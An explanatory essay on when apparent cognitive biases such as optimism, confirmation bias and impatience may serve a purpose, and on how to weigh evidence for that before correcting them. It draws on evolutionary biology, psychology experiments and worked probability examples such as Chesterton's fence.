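
### Looking for the other bias

Suppose a doctoral student expects to finish each chapter in a month and always takes two. Before his supervisor persuades him to be realistic, she should look at how he works as well as what he believes. If he works about the right amount despite his optimism, something else is probably holding him back, and the optimism may be making up for it. If he is wearing himself out on a hopeless chapter, his optimism is already stronger than anything it might usefully offset.

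She can then ask what else raises or lowers his effort. Procrastination and fear of criticism would both lower it, so optimism could offset either. Perfectionism might raise it, in which case his optimism would add to the problem. If he started late on the chapters he was realistic about, or abandoned them, that is some evidence that he needs the optimism, though those chapters may have been harder.

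The answer may differ from one decision to another. Optimism may keep him writing, but it won't help him choose when to give up his flat. He could keep hoping to finish in a month and still allow two months in any plan that depends on when he finishes. If procrastination turns out to be the other bias, his supervisor could set weekly deadlines before she challenges his estimates, so he doesn't lose the optimism while he still depends on it.

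The supervisor also needs separate evidence that the other bias exists. She can check whether her student puts off his work, but such evidence isn't always available. Econlib's *Escaping Paternalism Book Club Part 2* quotes a suggestion that optimism helped early humans by counterbalancing the fear of death that came with conscious foresight. That may be true, but nobody can measure how afraid early humans were.

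## Test the proposed purpose against other explanations

The idea that optimism calmed early humans' fear of death is easy to believe but hard to check. Biologists have the same difficulty explaining animal behavior. In 1976 David Barash placed a stuffed male bluebird near the nests of two pairs of mountain bluebirds while the males were out looking for food, once before the females laid their eggs and twice afterwards. The first time, each returning male attacked the dummy and was aggressive towards his mate. The next two times, the males took less interest in the dummy and hardly bothered their mates. Barash concluded that the males were guarding against infidelity, which is less of a threat once the eggs are laid.

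Gould and Lewontin (1979), in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, point out that the males may have recognised the dummy the second time. Barash could have checked by showing the dummy to other males for the first time after the eggs were laid, but he didn't. When another team tried a similar experiment with eastern bluebirds, the males never attacked their mates. The team still accepted Barash's explanation, and suggested that eastern males avoid driving a mate away because they have more trouble finding a new one.

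### How much a good story is worth

Gould and Lewontin complain that "plausible stories can always be told". A story that fits the facts is weak evidence of a purpose because people can also invent such stories for useless traits.

Suppose 300 of 1,000 apparent biases have a hidden purpose. Suppose also that researchers can think of a convincing purpose for 90 percent of the useful biases and 60 percent of the useless ones. They then test a prediction from each proposed purpose, and it comes true for 80 percent of the useful biases tested and 20 percent of the useless ones.

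| Apparent biases | With a purpose | Without one | Share with a purpose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| Researchers find a convincing story | 270 | 420 | 39% |
| The story's prediction comes true | 216 | 84 | 72% |
| The story's prediction fails | 54 | 336 | 14% |

The story alone raises the probability of a purpose from 0.30 to only 0.39. A successful prediction then raises it to 0.72, and a failed one lowers it to 0.14.

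The test loses most of its value if researchers excuse its failures. Suppose they explain away half of the failed predictions, as the second bluebird team did, and count those stories as confirmed. Then 90 percent of the useful biases and 60 percent of the useless ones pass, the same rates as for finding a story in the first place. Passing raises the probability that a bias is useful only to 0.49. It therefore helps to write down, before looking at the results, which ones would count against the proposed purpose.

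### By-products, constraints, chance and habit

The evolutionary biologist George Williams thought that anyone who calls a trait an adaptation has to show that it is one. Dawkins, in *Foxes in the Show*, recalls Williams's example of a fox that keeps running along its own track through the snow. Its paws flatten the snow, so each trip is easier than the last. But paws did not evolve to flatten snow. They can't help doing so, which makes the easier trip a by-product, even though it benefits the fox.

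Other traits are unavoidable by-products of how something is built. An architect who rests a dome on round arches can't avoid leaving tapering triangular spaces, called spandrels, between the arches. In St Mark's in Venice, mosaics fill the spandrels so neatly that a visitor might think the builders wanted triangles for the pictures. Gould and Lewontin suspect a similar mistake in a Boston museum's suggestion that *Tyrannosaurus* used its tiny front legs to help itself up. The animal may have used them that way, but they may have shrunk only because of how its head and hind legs grew.

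Chance also affects which traits spread. Gould and Lewontin give a formula by which a new mutation with a 1 percent advantage has about a 2 percent chance of becoming established. Slightly harmful mutations sometimes spread by luck. Individuals can also come to fit their surroundings without selection on the trait involved. Genetically identical members of a coral colony grow into different shapes in different currents. Similarly, an employee may report only good news because her last manager shouted at people who brought bad news.

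These explanations lead to different expectations about a bias. A by-product should be present when the trait that produces it is present and absent when it isn't, whether or not the bias helps. A bias caused by a constraint should appear in nearly everyone, even in situations where it does harm. The employee's habit, by contrast, should be missing in colleagues who had a calmer manager, and it may fade under her new manager. Chance is harder to test, but if it explains why two populations differ in a bias, that difference needn't correspond to any difference in how they live.

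Whatever produced a bias, evidence that it is useful now is a reason for care in correcting it.

### Why researchers look for purposes anyway

The psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby argue that looking for purposes is useful in practice. Researchers who first work out what problems a mind had to solve know what to look for, and may find abilities that others miss when they compare people only with the rules of logic or economics.

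Their best-known example uses a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. In one version, people have to decide which of four birds to check to find out whether any breaks the rule "If a bird is a swan, then it is white." They are told only the species of the first two birds, a swan and a parrot, and only the colour of the other two, which are black and white. The right answer is to check the swan and the black bird. Fewer than 25 percent of people solve puzzles like this. When the rule is that anyone who borrows a car must fill the tank, 65 to 80 percent correctly check the person who borrowed the car and the person who didn't fill the tank.

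Psychologists already knew that some familiar rules make the puzzle easier, and Cosmides and Tooby had a theory about which ones. Cooperation is unlikely to evolve unless cooperators can notice cheats, so people should be good at looking for someone who takes a benefit without meeting the conditions for it. They also report that people don't show this skill when the rule-breaker would have made only an innocent mistake, which general skill at logic doesn't easily explain. Critics object that the two puzzles are different tasks, since one is to check whether a rule is true and the other is to find who has broken it. The critics may be right that no special mechanism exists, but the theory did lead to predictions that could have failed.

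In *Three kinds of adaptationism*, Godfrey-Smith separates the advice to look for good design from any claim about how much of nature has been shaped by selection. A researcher can follow the advice and still expect most searches to fail. Gould and Lewontin are closer to this position than their tone suggests. They regard selection as the most important cause of evolution, and they say they would object less to stories about purpose if biologists abandoned the ones that failed a test.

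### Predictions that separate the explanations

If a bias exists because it provides a benefit, it should change when the benefit does. Cosmides and Tooby give the example of a bird that can feed in either of two places. Both provide about 200 seeds a day on average, but one provides close to 200 every day and the other anywhere from 50 to 400. A bird that needs 100 seeds to survive until tomorrow should choose the steady place, while one that needs 300 should choose the variable one. People in experiments also prefer the safe option when they need less than the average result and the risky one when they need more, which a fixed dislike of risk would not explain.

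If a trait serves a purpose, it should also be found where it can serve it. In a story Gould and Lewontin retell, the philosopher Herbert Spencer told the scientist Francis Galton that fingertip ridges must protect the delicate mouths of the sweat glands between them. Galton replied that the glands open along the tops of the ridges, so the ridges could not protect them.

Sometimes a model produces the bias without anyone building it in. In experiments with money, people are often generous to strangers they don't expect to meet again, which many economists consider irrational. Cosmides and Tooby describe simulations in which agents could evolve any level of willingness to cooperate in encounters they believed would not be repeated. They evolved to cooperate 70 to 90 percent of the time, even when half or more of all encounters really were one-offs. This is error management again, because losing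 a long-term partner does more harm than wasting one favour. The result shows only that selection could have made people generous. It would be much weaker evidence for this if the modellers had adjusted the payoffs until generosity appeared.

The most useful test for a would-be reformer is to remove the bias from some randomly chosen people and see whether they do worse than the rest. Researchers can rarely do this with a lasting bias, so they often compare people who have it with people who don't. But these groups may differ in many other ways.

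### Several purposes for confirmation bias

Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that agrees with what one already believes. Psychologists usually trace the idea to an experiment that Wason published in 1960. He told people that 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule, and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three numbers. Someone who suspected "numbers going up by two" would typically try 8, 10, 12, hear that it fitted, and become more confident. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Only 6 of the 29 participants found the rule without first announcing a wrong rule.

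Researchers have since proposed at least four purposes for the bias. They can't all be rival explanations of the same thing, because the label covers how people choose tests, pick sources, invent arguments and learn from results. Gould and Lewontin use the human chin to warn against treating several things as one. The chin looks like a single trait but results from two separate areas of growth, and biologists who treated it as one trait misunderstood how it evolved.

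In 1987 Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha argued that testing cases where you expect a hypothesis to hold is often the quickest way to find out that it is wrong. Suppose 50 of a factory's 1,000 machines are faulty. A mechanic thinks the faulty machines are exactly the 50 in a certain batch, but only 20 machines in that batch are faulty. If she checks a machine from the batch, she has a 60 percent chance of finding out she is wrong, because 30 of the 50 work. If she checks one from outside it, she has only about a 3 percent chance, because 30 of the other 950 are faulty.

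Her method works well because faults are rare and she suspects about the right number of machines. It fails in Wason's number puzzle because the true rule is much broader than most guesses, so nearly every test that fits the guess gets a "yes". If people used the method only where it works, they would drop it when what they were looking for was common. Wason's participants mostly kept using it, although they couldn't have known at the start how broad the rule was. Their behaviour looks more like a generally useful habit than a choice suited to the problem.

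Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber think that people reason mainly to persuade others and to avoid being fooled by them. Someone arguing a case benefits from looking for reasons on her own side, since her opponents will supply the reasons against it. If this theory is right, people should be less critical of their own arguments than of other people's. In 2016 Mercier and three colleagues tested this prediction by showing people some of their own earlier arguments as if they came from someone else. More than half of those who didn't notice the trick rejected the arguments.

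Mercier and Sperber also expect people to reason better in groups. In a 1998 experiment by David Moshman and Molly Geil, 9 percent of people working alone solved Wason's card puzzle, compared with 75 percent of groups of five or six. If only groups with a member who could solve it alone had succeeded, the group success rate would have been only about 40 percent, so discussion must have helped. Both results fit the theory, but neither shows that reasoning evolved for argument. People may instead have learned from experience that other people's claims need more checking than their own.

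*The adaptive nature of confirmation bias* (Brody, Friston and colleagues, 2026) reviews models in which learning more from good results than from bad ones can help, depending on how rewards are distributed. Suppose an angler rates each pool between 0 and 1. After a day with a catch, she moves the pool's rating 30 percent of the way to 1, but after a day without one, she moves it only 10 percent of the way to 0. A pool where she succeeds on 30 percent of days ends up rated around 0.56, and one where she succeeds on 10 percent ends up around 0.25. Both ratings are too high, but the gap between them is 0.31 instead of the true 0.20, so she is less likely to pick the poorer pool by mistake.

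If she succeeds on 90 and 70 percent of days, her ratings will be around 0.96 and 0.88, and the gap shrinks to about 0.09, so the bias now makes the pools harder to tell apart. If this account is right, people should favour good news more when rewards are scarce. But Brody and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Samuel Gershman as a sign that people don't always adjust this way.

### The best source in a mathematical model

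Brody and colleagues add a fourth purpose. They prove that, under certain conditions, people make the fewest mistakes by consulting sources close to their own view. Their example is someone who chooses a newspaper to help her judge what will happen to energy prices. She has to decide between two hypotheses, and each source answers yes or no. The model gives every hypothesis and every source an angle. If the hypothesis at angle *h* is true, a source at angle *s* says yes with probability

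cos²((*s* − *h*)/2).

A source at the same angle as a hypothesis always answers yes when that hypothesis is true. As a person becomes more confident in one hypothesis, the angle of the best source for her next question gets closer to that hypothesis's angle. If she always picks the best source, she needs to remember only the latest answer, and her chance of error falls exponentially with the number of answers.

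But in this model, a source that leans toward a person's favoured hypothesis can still disprove it. In one of Brody and colleagues' examples, such a source would always say yes if her hypothesis were true, and would say yes 85 percent of the time if it were false. A single no would therefore prove her wrong. A newspaper that praises her party whatever happens can't provide this test.

She also has to change her mind much faster than most people. If she starts 70 percent sure and asks the best source, a yes makes her 77 percent sure and a no leaves her only 23 percent sure. After ten answers she is about 95 percent sure of whichever hypothesis the last answer favoured. One unexpected answer can then reverse her opinion, which is why she can forget the earlier ones. The usual complaint about confirmation bias is the opposite, that people keep their opinions despite contrary evidence.

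The advantage of following her beliefs is also smaller than it first appears. Brody and colleagues compare this strategy with repeatedly asking one weak source, which says yes 58 percent of the time under one hypothesis and 47 percent under the other. A good fixed source does much better. In the example, if she always asks the source that matches the hypothesis she favoured at the start, and each answer is independent of the others, her chance of error after ten answers is 6.2 percent, compared with 4.5 percent if she keeps choosing the best source. From then on, the two chances shrink at nearly the same rate. She needs to remember only whether she has ever heard a no.

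The proof makes other assumptions that may not hold for real readers. It requires an unlimited range of sources, none of them deceptive. Brody and colleagues warn that confirmation bias can be harmful when a source sets out to mislead. The sources must also be incompatible, meaning that reading two newspapers in one order leads to different beliefs from reading them in the other. A thermometer and a barometer don't meet this condition, because they provide the same evidence in either order. People's judgements often depend on order, but that could result from a weakness of memory or attention rather than from incompatible sources.

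The advice can change when a reader has only two newspapers to choose from. In another example from Brody and colleagues, a reader who is 70 percent sure can take a paper close to her view or one closer to the opposite view. The first reduces her chance of error from 30 to 27 percent. The second doesn't reduce it, because she would keep her opinion whatever she read, but it provides nearly twice as much information about how confident she should be. Brody and colleagues leave open whether people aim to reduce error or to learn how confident they should be.

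An experiment could separate this account from the argument theory by letting people choose sources in private, paying them for correct answers, and giving them nobody to persuade. If people choose for accuracy, they should prefer sympathetic sources that could still disagree with them, and take any disagreement seriously. If they want material for an argument, they should prefer sources that will agree with them regardless, especially when they expect a debate. The argument theory currently has better evidence, though mainly about how people produce and judge arguments. The 2026 proof shows that a preference for sympathetic sources can be sensible, but not that people's actual preference is sensible.

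### Whether healthy minds need illusions

Some psychologists have argued that people stay well partly by overestimating themselves and their control over events. Influential evidence came from a 1979 study by Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson, in which students judged how much control pressing a button gave them over a green light. When they had none, depressed students tended to notice, while the others thought they had some. Psychologists named this effect depressive realism. *Illusions of causality* (2015) describes an early explanation, which was that depressed people lack flattering biases that protect everyone else. If so, correcting those biases might make people ill.

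This would have been weak evidence even if the effect were reliable, because depression might cause the accuracy rather than result from it. A simpler explanation is that depressed people press the button less often, as *Illusions of causality* and *Mediating Role of Activity Level in the Depressive Realism Effect* (2012) suggest. Suppose the light comes on in 75 percent of 40 rounds, whatever anyone does. Someone who presses 36 times will see the light follow a press about 27 times, but someone who presses 20 times will see this only about 15 times. The second person sees fewer coincidences and so is less likely to believe in a connection, without being any better at judging causes.

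The cheerful students may not have been wrong. *Accounting for individual differences in human associative learning* (2013) reports that the effect appeared only when the light came on often and there were long gaps between rounds. During the gaps, nobody could press the button and the light stayed off, so anyone who counted the gaps as evidence would have correctly concluded that the light was more likely to come on when the button was pressed.

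In *Sadder ≠ Wiser* (2022), Dev, Moore and colleagues repeated the test with 246 online workers and 134 students, under a plan registered in advance. Neuroscience News' *New Study Undermines the Theory That Depressed People Are Just More Realistic* describes the procedure. In each of 40 rounds, participants chose whether to press a button and then saw either a lightbulb or a black box. The button did nothing for two of the groups, and the light came on a quarter of the time for one and three quarters of the time for the other. A third group had some control over the light. Participants also estimated their own scores on an intelligence test.

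Dev and colleagues found no evidence that people with more symptoms of depression were less prone to illusions of control or to overconfidence. Among the online workers, those with more symptoms overestimated their control, though anxiety may explain this. *Biased belief priors versus biased belief updating* (2022) also suggests that depressed people's low expectations are not simply accurate. People with higher depression scores expected fewer others to choose them as a teammate, but how often others chose them did not explain the difference.

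Flattering illusions might still benefit people in some other way, but the supposed accuracy of depressed people is no longer evidence that they do. Moore warns managers against hiring someone depressed in the hope of better judgement. These experiments also give therapists no reason to leave a patient's illusion of control alone for fear that the truth would depress her.

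## Ask whom the purpose serves and whether it still applies

Even if flattering illusions protected people from depression, an airline would still want pilots who knew how much control they had over the plane. Good evidence that a bias serves a purpose shows only that it benefits somebody in some conditions. Anyone deciding whether to keep the bias also needs to know who benefits and whether those conditions still exist.

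### The evolutionary optimality challenge

In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) ask why people have not already evolved a supposed improvement, a question they named the "evolutionary optimality challenge." Bostrom and colleagues describe three acceptable answers.

In an altered tradeoff, a compromise that suited our ancestors no longer suits us. A hunter-gatherer had to notice movement at the edge of his vision in case it came from a predator. An office worker has less need to watch her surroundings and more need to concentrate for hours on a spreadsheet. A drug that improved her concentration but made her less aware of her surroundings might help her, although it would have endangered the hunter-gatherer. This is an example of mismatch, a difference between the conditions in which a trait was useful and those in which it now operates.

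Evolutionary incapacity means selection couldn't have produced an improvement, even if it would have helped. Before surgery was available, appendicitis could easily kill, so our ancestors might have been better off without an appendix. But a small appendix is more prone to inflammation than a large one, so selection may have been unable to eliminate it by gradual shrinking, whereas a surgeon can remove it all at once.

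Value discordance means people want something other than what selection favours. For example, people soon get used to good fortune and want more. This presumably kept our ancestors from becoming complacent, but many people today would rather be content.

A good answer removes one reason for suspicion but doesn't show that the change is safe. Mice genetically engineered to have better memories were also more sensitive to pain. If the answer is value discordance, Bostrom and colleagues say a reformer should work out how the change would have reduced survival or reproduction, then decide whether she can accept that effect. If several explanations of a trait are plausible, she should work out what each one implies. For example, a judge has no use for confirmation bias if it exists to help people win arguments, but she may benefit from it if it helps people choose informative sources.

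*The Evolutionary Heuristic and Rationality Techniques*, a post on LessWrong, applies the challenge to advice on how to reason better. The challenge is to explain why, if a technique works, people don't use it naturally. In the post's main example, the availability heuristic can lead someone who remembers a news story about a shark attack to greatly overestimate the danger of swimming. The heuristic was less misleading on the African savannah, where people who heard that a lion had eaten someone were probably hearing about a member of their own band or a neighbouring one.

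The risk a story indicates depends on how many people it could have been about. One death a year among 500 people in neighbouring bands is a risk of 1 in 500, which is worth worrying about. One death a year among 300 million Americans is a risk 600,000 times smaller, but the story may be just as vivid. The author recommends looking up the statistics. That is good advice for dangers people know only from the news, but stories from nearby are still useful evidence. A woman who hears that a burglar has robbed two of her neighbours is right to check her locks.

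The author explains the value of large scientific trials in the same way. A band of 50 people couldn't run an experiment on 1,000, and it had no printing press to spread the results. One reader suggests that writing is an example of evolutionary incapacity, since selection couldn't have given people erasable skin and fingers that produce ink.

The author also hoped the challenge would identify techniques that probably don't work, but had trouble finding an example. An early version of the post used an attempt to improve people's probability estimates. The author withdrew it after a reader pointed out that our ancestors had little need to state probabilities, so there might be plenty of room for improvement. If one reader's objection can change the answer, the challenge is more useful for suggesting what to test than for predicting the result.

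### What serves genes may not serve the person

The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West have argued that a trait can serve a person's genes without serving the person. Selection favours genes that leave more copies of themselves, which usually, but not always, requires keeping the body alive and healthy. *Can evolution get us off the hook?* (Boudry, Vlerick and McKay, 2014) cites this argument and gives the example of a bee that dies when she stings. She shares 75 percent of her genes with her sisters, so genes that make her defend the hive can spread even though she gains nothing herself.

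The same may be true of men who overestimate women's sexual interest. If Haselton and Buss are right, the bias exists because men who had it once had more children. A man who wants no children doesn't value that benefit, but he still gets rejected, and women still have to deal with his unwanted advances.

A trait that is bad for a person's genes can also be good for her neighbours. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a drug that makes people more compassionate. An unusually compassionate ancestor might have spared enemies who later came back, or helped people who never returned the favour. She would have left fewer descendants, but the people around her could have been better off. So the evolutionary explanation of why people aren't kinder is a poor argument against making them kinder.

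### Whether an evolved purpose excuses an error

Boudry and colleagues also think that an error does not become rational just because the tendency behind it helped our ancestors. One of their main examples is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that after a long run of one result the other is due. The psychologist Steven Pinker has defended this belief, arguing that it would rarely be a fallacy in a world without casinos because many natural events do become more likely the longer it has been since they last happened. After five days of rain, for instance, a dry day may well be due. Roulette wheels are unusual because their makers design them to have no such pattern.

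Boudry and colleagues reply that our environment now includes casinos. An experienced gambler has enough evidence to see that each spin of a roulette wheel is independent of the last, and many gamblers feel the pull of the gambler's fallacy but resist it. If we call a man rational for giving in to it because the same habit helped his ancestors predict the weather, we credit him with what natural selection did.

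They do accept another kind of defence, such as the one Hertwig and Gigerenzer offered for people's answers to the Linda problem, because it denies that those answers were errors and doesn't depend on how minds evolved.

Gigerenzer and other researchers who judge minds by their fit to an environment reply that a rule is ecologically rational to the degree that it suits the structure of an environment, whether or not people know why it works. To catch a ball, a fielder keeps her eyes on it and adjusts her running speed so that the angle of her gaze stays constant. Most fielders don't know they do this, and they are poor at predicting where a ball will land if they have to stand still. But the rule gets them to the ball, which is what they want. People can also know more about their rules than critics assume. Some people who guess that a city they have heard of is larger than one they haven't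 can explain why this makes sense, and they drop the rule when they have other evidence against it.

Much of this disagreement is about whether the person deserves credit, which matters little when deciding whether to correct a bias. That decision depends on whether the rule works where the person is using it. By the ecological standard too, a habit that suits the weather doesn't suit a roulette wheel, so the gambler shouldn't use it there. A good rule can also stop working because other people exploit it. Boudry and colleagues point out that advertisers pay to make brands familiar instead of making the products better, so a shopper who trusts familiar names may choose badly.

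### Impatience and the risk of losing a reward

It is harder to say whether impatience still serves a purpose. Most people value a reward less the longer they have to wait for it, which psychologists call delay discounting. One good reason is that the reward may never arrive, because the person who promised it may forget, die or go bankrupt.

Let *λ* be the hazard rate, the risk per month of losing a reward that is still on offer. If *λ* is constant, the chance that the reward survives for *t* months is

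e^(−*λt*).

Someone who knows *λ*, and has no other reason to prefer money sooner, should multiply the reward by this chance. This produces exponential discounting, in which an extra six months reduces the value by the same proportion whether the six months start today or next year.

In 1998 Peter Sozou considered what happens when the person doesn't know *λ*. Suppose she thinks low rates are likelier than high ones, and that her beliefs follow an exponential distribution with mean *k*. To find the overall chance of survival, she averages over all the possible rates:

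∫ (1/*k*) e^(−*λ*/*k*) e^(−*λt*) d*λ* = 1 / (1 + *kt*),

where the integral runs from zero to infinity. This curve is a hyperbola, which drops steeply at first and then flattens out. Said (2018), in *Hyperbolic discounting*, gives the intuition. If a promise is still good after 80 months, it was probably a safe one, so waiting another 20 months adds little risk.

Said also describes a pattern that the psychologist George Ainslie discovered in the early 1980s. Many people prefer $50 now to $100 in six months, but don't prefer $50 in three months to $100 in nine. The table compares a woman who knows that the risk is about 0.15 a month with one who is uncertain and has a *k* of 0.25. These numbers are chosen so that both value $100 in six months at $40.

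| Reward | Value if she knows the risk | Value if she is uncertain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $50 now | $50.00 | $50.00 |
| $100 in 6 months | $40.00 | $40.00 |
| $50 in 3 months | $31.62 | $28.57 |
| $100 in 9 months | $25.30 | $30.77 |

The woman who knows the risk chooses the $50 both times. The uncertain woman takes $50 if she can have it now, but prefers to wait for $100 when both rewards are delayed by another three months. Standard economic theory treats this reversal as irrational, but she has only multiplied each reward by her chance of getting it.

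People also change their minds as a reward gets closer, and Sozou's model doesn't explain that. Suppose the uncertain woman chooses $100 in nine months over $50 in three, and after three months both promises still stand. That suggests the risk is low, so her average estimate of it falls from *k* to *k*/(1 + *kt*), or from 0.25 to about 0.14 a month. The $100 is now six months away and worth about $54 to her, so she still prefers it to $50 on the spot. Dasgupta and Maskin raise this problem in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, where they want to explain why some people start saving for Christmas early in the year and then spend the money on a summer holiday.

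Their own explanation depends on uncertainty about when a reward will arrive. In their example, a blackbird can watch either a raspberry bush or a blackberry bush, and a flock of crows may strip the fruit first. Suppose the raspberries are worth 100 points and should ripen in 5 days, while the blackberries are worth 140 and should ripen in 10. Each day before then, the fruit has a 5 percent chance of ripening early. The crows arrive at a rate of 10 percent a day.

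At the start, the raspberries are worth about 65 points after allowing for the crows, and the blackberries about 70, so the bird should watch the blackberries. After four days with nothing ripe, the raspberries are worth about 91 and the blackberries about 88, so it should switch to the raspberries. The bird is right to grow more impatient, because the blackberries were attractive partly for their chance of ripening early, and that chance has fallen.

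But Christmas never comes early, so the passing months give a saver no new reason to spend her Christmas money. If humans evolved the blackbird's kind of impatience, hers is now a mismatch, and she has good reason to resist it unless something else, such as overconfidence, already offsets it. Dasgupta and Maskin note that some people protect themselves by putting the money in an account they can't easily draw on.

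Some evidence suggests that beliefs about risk contribute to impatience. *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* reports that people's estimates of their chance of receiving a reward fell hyperbolically with the delay, as Sozou's theory predicts. People whose estimates fell faster also discounted more steeply. This is only a correlation, and impatient people may have given low estimates to justify their choices.

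### Children and broken promises

Kidd, Palmeri and Aslin (2013), in *Rational snacking*, changed the risk themselves. They gave 28 children, aged from three and a half to nearly six, the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one marshmallow now or wait for an adult to return and have two. Before the test, each child did an art project with the adult, who offered to fetch new art supplies to replace some worn crayons and, later, a set of large stickers to replace one small one. She brought half the children what she had promised, but came back to the others empty-handed both times and apologised.

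She then put a marshmallow in front of the child, promised a second one if the child waited, and left the room for up to 15 minutes. Children who had met the reliable adult waited an average of 12 minutes and 2 seconds, and 9 of the 14 lasted the full time. The others averaged 3 minutes and 2 seconds, and 1 of the 14 lasted the full time. Kidd and colleagues had assigned the children at random, so differences in self-control are unlikely to explain such a large gap. They found no sign that the two groups were in different moods.

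Later studies found the same pattern but a smaller effect. In *Varieties of trust in preschoolers' learning and practical decisions*, Pesch and Koenig (2018) tested 75 children aged three and four. With a reliable adult, 72 percent waited the full 15 minutes, compared with 40 percent when the adult had failed to bring what she promised. When she brought extra supplies but said she was keeping the best ones for herself, 28 percent waited. The website Silicon Canals describes a 2020 University of Michigan study of 60 children that also found a smaller effect than the original. The original nine-minute gap was probably a lucky result from a small sample, but children do seem to wait less for adults who have let them down.

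The same may be true beyond early childhood. *Delaying gratification depends on social trust* reports that participants were less willing to wait for rewards from people who seemed untrustworthy.

Impatience can therefore serve a child who has learned that adults break their promises. The habit becomes a mismatch if she brings it to a school where teachers keep their promises, even though the conditions it suited are only a few years old. A teacher could make and keep small promises before trying to train the child's willpower. Changing her expectations may take longer than it did in the laboratory, where the children were judging a stranger they had known for a few minutes.

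### Whether less biased people live better

If a bias still benefits the people who have it, people with less of it should be worse off. Most available studies suggest the opposite. In 2007 Wändi Bruine de Bruin, Andrew Parker and Baruch Fischhoff gave adults seven tests of decision-making, which covered errors such as overconfidence and honouring sunk costs. People who did better reported fewer of the bad experiences that tend to follow from poor decisions. This held after the researchers controlled for cognitive ability and demographics. But the study relied on self-reports, and a combined score is weak evidence about any one bias.

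Impatience has received more attention. The systematic review *Does temporal discounting explain unhealthy behavior?* links steep discounting to many kinds of unhealthy behaviour. Early follow-ups of the marshmallow test also found that waiting time correlated strongly with success at school. Collins, in *The marshmallow test held up OK*, gives its correlations with scores on the SAT, an American university entrance test, as 0.57 for mathematics and 0.42 for verbal ability.

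In *Revisiting the Marshmallow Test*, Watts, Duncan and Quan followed a larger group, concentrating on children whose mothers had not completed college. They found a much weaker relationship between waiting and later achievement. Each extra minute of waiting at age four predicted about a tenth of a standard deviation more achievement at 15, half the size of the original relationship. Adjusting for family background, early cognitive ability and the home environment cut this by two thirds, to about 0.03 of a standard deviation per minute. According to Silicon Canals, most of the difference was between children who waited at least 20 seconds and those who didn't. Silicon Canals also describes a 2024 study that followed 702 people to age 26 and found almost no significant relationships after similar adjustments.

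The adjustments matter because more intelligent children tend to be better at both waiting and school. Suppose the correlation between waiting and intelligence is 0.4, and the correlation between intelligence and achievement is 0.6. Even if waiting had no effect on achievement, the two would have a correlation of 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.24. An observed correlation of 0.30 would then mostly reflect intelligence. Watts and colleagues, quoted in Conversable Economist's *The Not-So-Triumphant Return of the Marshmallow Test* (2018), warn that teaching children to wait without improving their broader abilities would probably do little for them later.

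However, the choice of analysis affects the result. *Same Data Set, Different Conclusions* describes a preregistered study that applied the original researchers' method to the same data and found significant relationships for three of five outcomes. Adjusting for intelligence can also remove too much. If patience helped a child concentrate and learn before she was four, part of her higher test score is a benefit of patience, and the adjustment removes it.

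None of these studies shows what would happen if an impatient child became patient, but they provide no evidence that impatience generally helps children later in life. Parents who want to preserve it for a child's own sake would need a reason specific to her circumstances, such as an older brother who eats whatever she saves.

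## Decide what to do when no purpose has been found

Parents who look for a reason to preserve their daughter's impatience may not find one. Perhaps it has no use, or perhaps they haven't noticed that her brother takes the biscuits if she waits. The more likely they were to find a purpose if one existed, the more their failure to find one counts against it.

### How much a failed search shows

The formula for Chesterton's reformer applies to biases too. It is easier to use here with *d*, the probability that a search would find a purpose if there were one, instead of the probability of missing it. If *a* is the probability of a purpose before anyone searches, the probability after a failed search is

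*a*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *ad*).

A failed search rules out a purpose only if the search could not have missed one. If the probability that a purpose exists is 0.5 before the search (*a* = 0.5), a failed search lowers it to 0.17 when the search had an 80% chance of finding an existing purpose (*d* = 0.8), and to 0.05 when that chance was 95% (*d* = 0.95).

To estimate *d*, it helps to ask where the purpose would show up and whether anyone looked there. Suppose a purchasing manager always expects deliveries to be later than they are, so she orders early. Her new boss checks the records for shortages, finds none, and decides that her pessimism is pointless. But he would also find none if her pessimism prevents them. He would learn more by checking for shortages in a department that doesn't order early. A reader of Stuart Armstrong's LessWrong post *The problem with Chesterton's Fence* (2016) gives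 the similar example of good locks, which look unnecessary because nobody sees the thief who tried the door and went away.

A second search helps only if it can find what the first one missed. Two independent searches that each have a *d* of 0.8 are as good as one with a *d* of 0.96, and they lower the probability that a purpose exists from 0.5 to 0.04. If the boss reads the same records twice, the probability stays at 0.17, where the first reading left it.

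### An inherited fence

Whether 0.17 is high enough to leave a bias alone depends on what is at stake. Nick Szabo, who applied Chesterton's rule to sunk costs, posed a puzzle that shows how to decide. A woman inherits remote land with a fence in an odd place from a relative she never knew. The neighbours won't explain the fence. She can pay an investigator to find out what it is for, keep maintaining it without knowing, or get rid of it.

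Szabo assumes that all the future upkeep would cost slightly more than hiring the investigator. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the total upkeep costs £1,000 in today's money, and that the investigator charges £900 and always finds the answer. The fence is worth £10,000 to her if it is useful and nothing otherwise, and removing it is free. If *q* is the probability that it is useful, her expected gains are as follows.

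| Choice | Expected gain (£) |
| --- | --- |
| Keep the fence | 10,000*q* − 1,000 |
| Remove it | 0 |
| Investigate, then decide | 9,000*q* − 900 |

She does better to remove the fence if *q* is below 10 percent and to keep it if *q* is above 10 percent. At exactly 10 percent, all three choices have an expected gain of zero, so investigating is never strictly the best choice. Szabo also recommends keeping the fence without hiring anyone, and treats the price the relative paid for it as a rough sign of its value.

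A cheaper investigator changes the answer. If he charges £300, investigating is the best choice whenever *q* is between about 3 and 70 percent.

Now suppose the woman starts with a probability of 0.5 and first reads her relative's letters, which don't mention the fence. If the letters had an 80 percent chance of revealing any use, the probability falls to 0.17, and she should keep the fence for an expected gain of £667. If they had a 95 percent chance, the probability falls to 0.05, and she should remove it because keeping it would lose her £524 on average. She found nothing in either case, but the right decision changes from keeping the fence to removing it when *d*, the chance that the letters would reveal a use, passes about 89 percent. If she can hire the £300 investigator, she should do so in both cases.

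The boss can make the same calculation about the purchasing manager's pessimism. Here the upkeep is the cost of storing goods that arrive early, and the £10,000 is what the shortages would cost. He can also run a trial, which the puzzle leaves out, by having her order on time for a month and go back to ordering early if that causes trouble.

### Objections to Chesterton's rule

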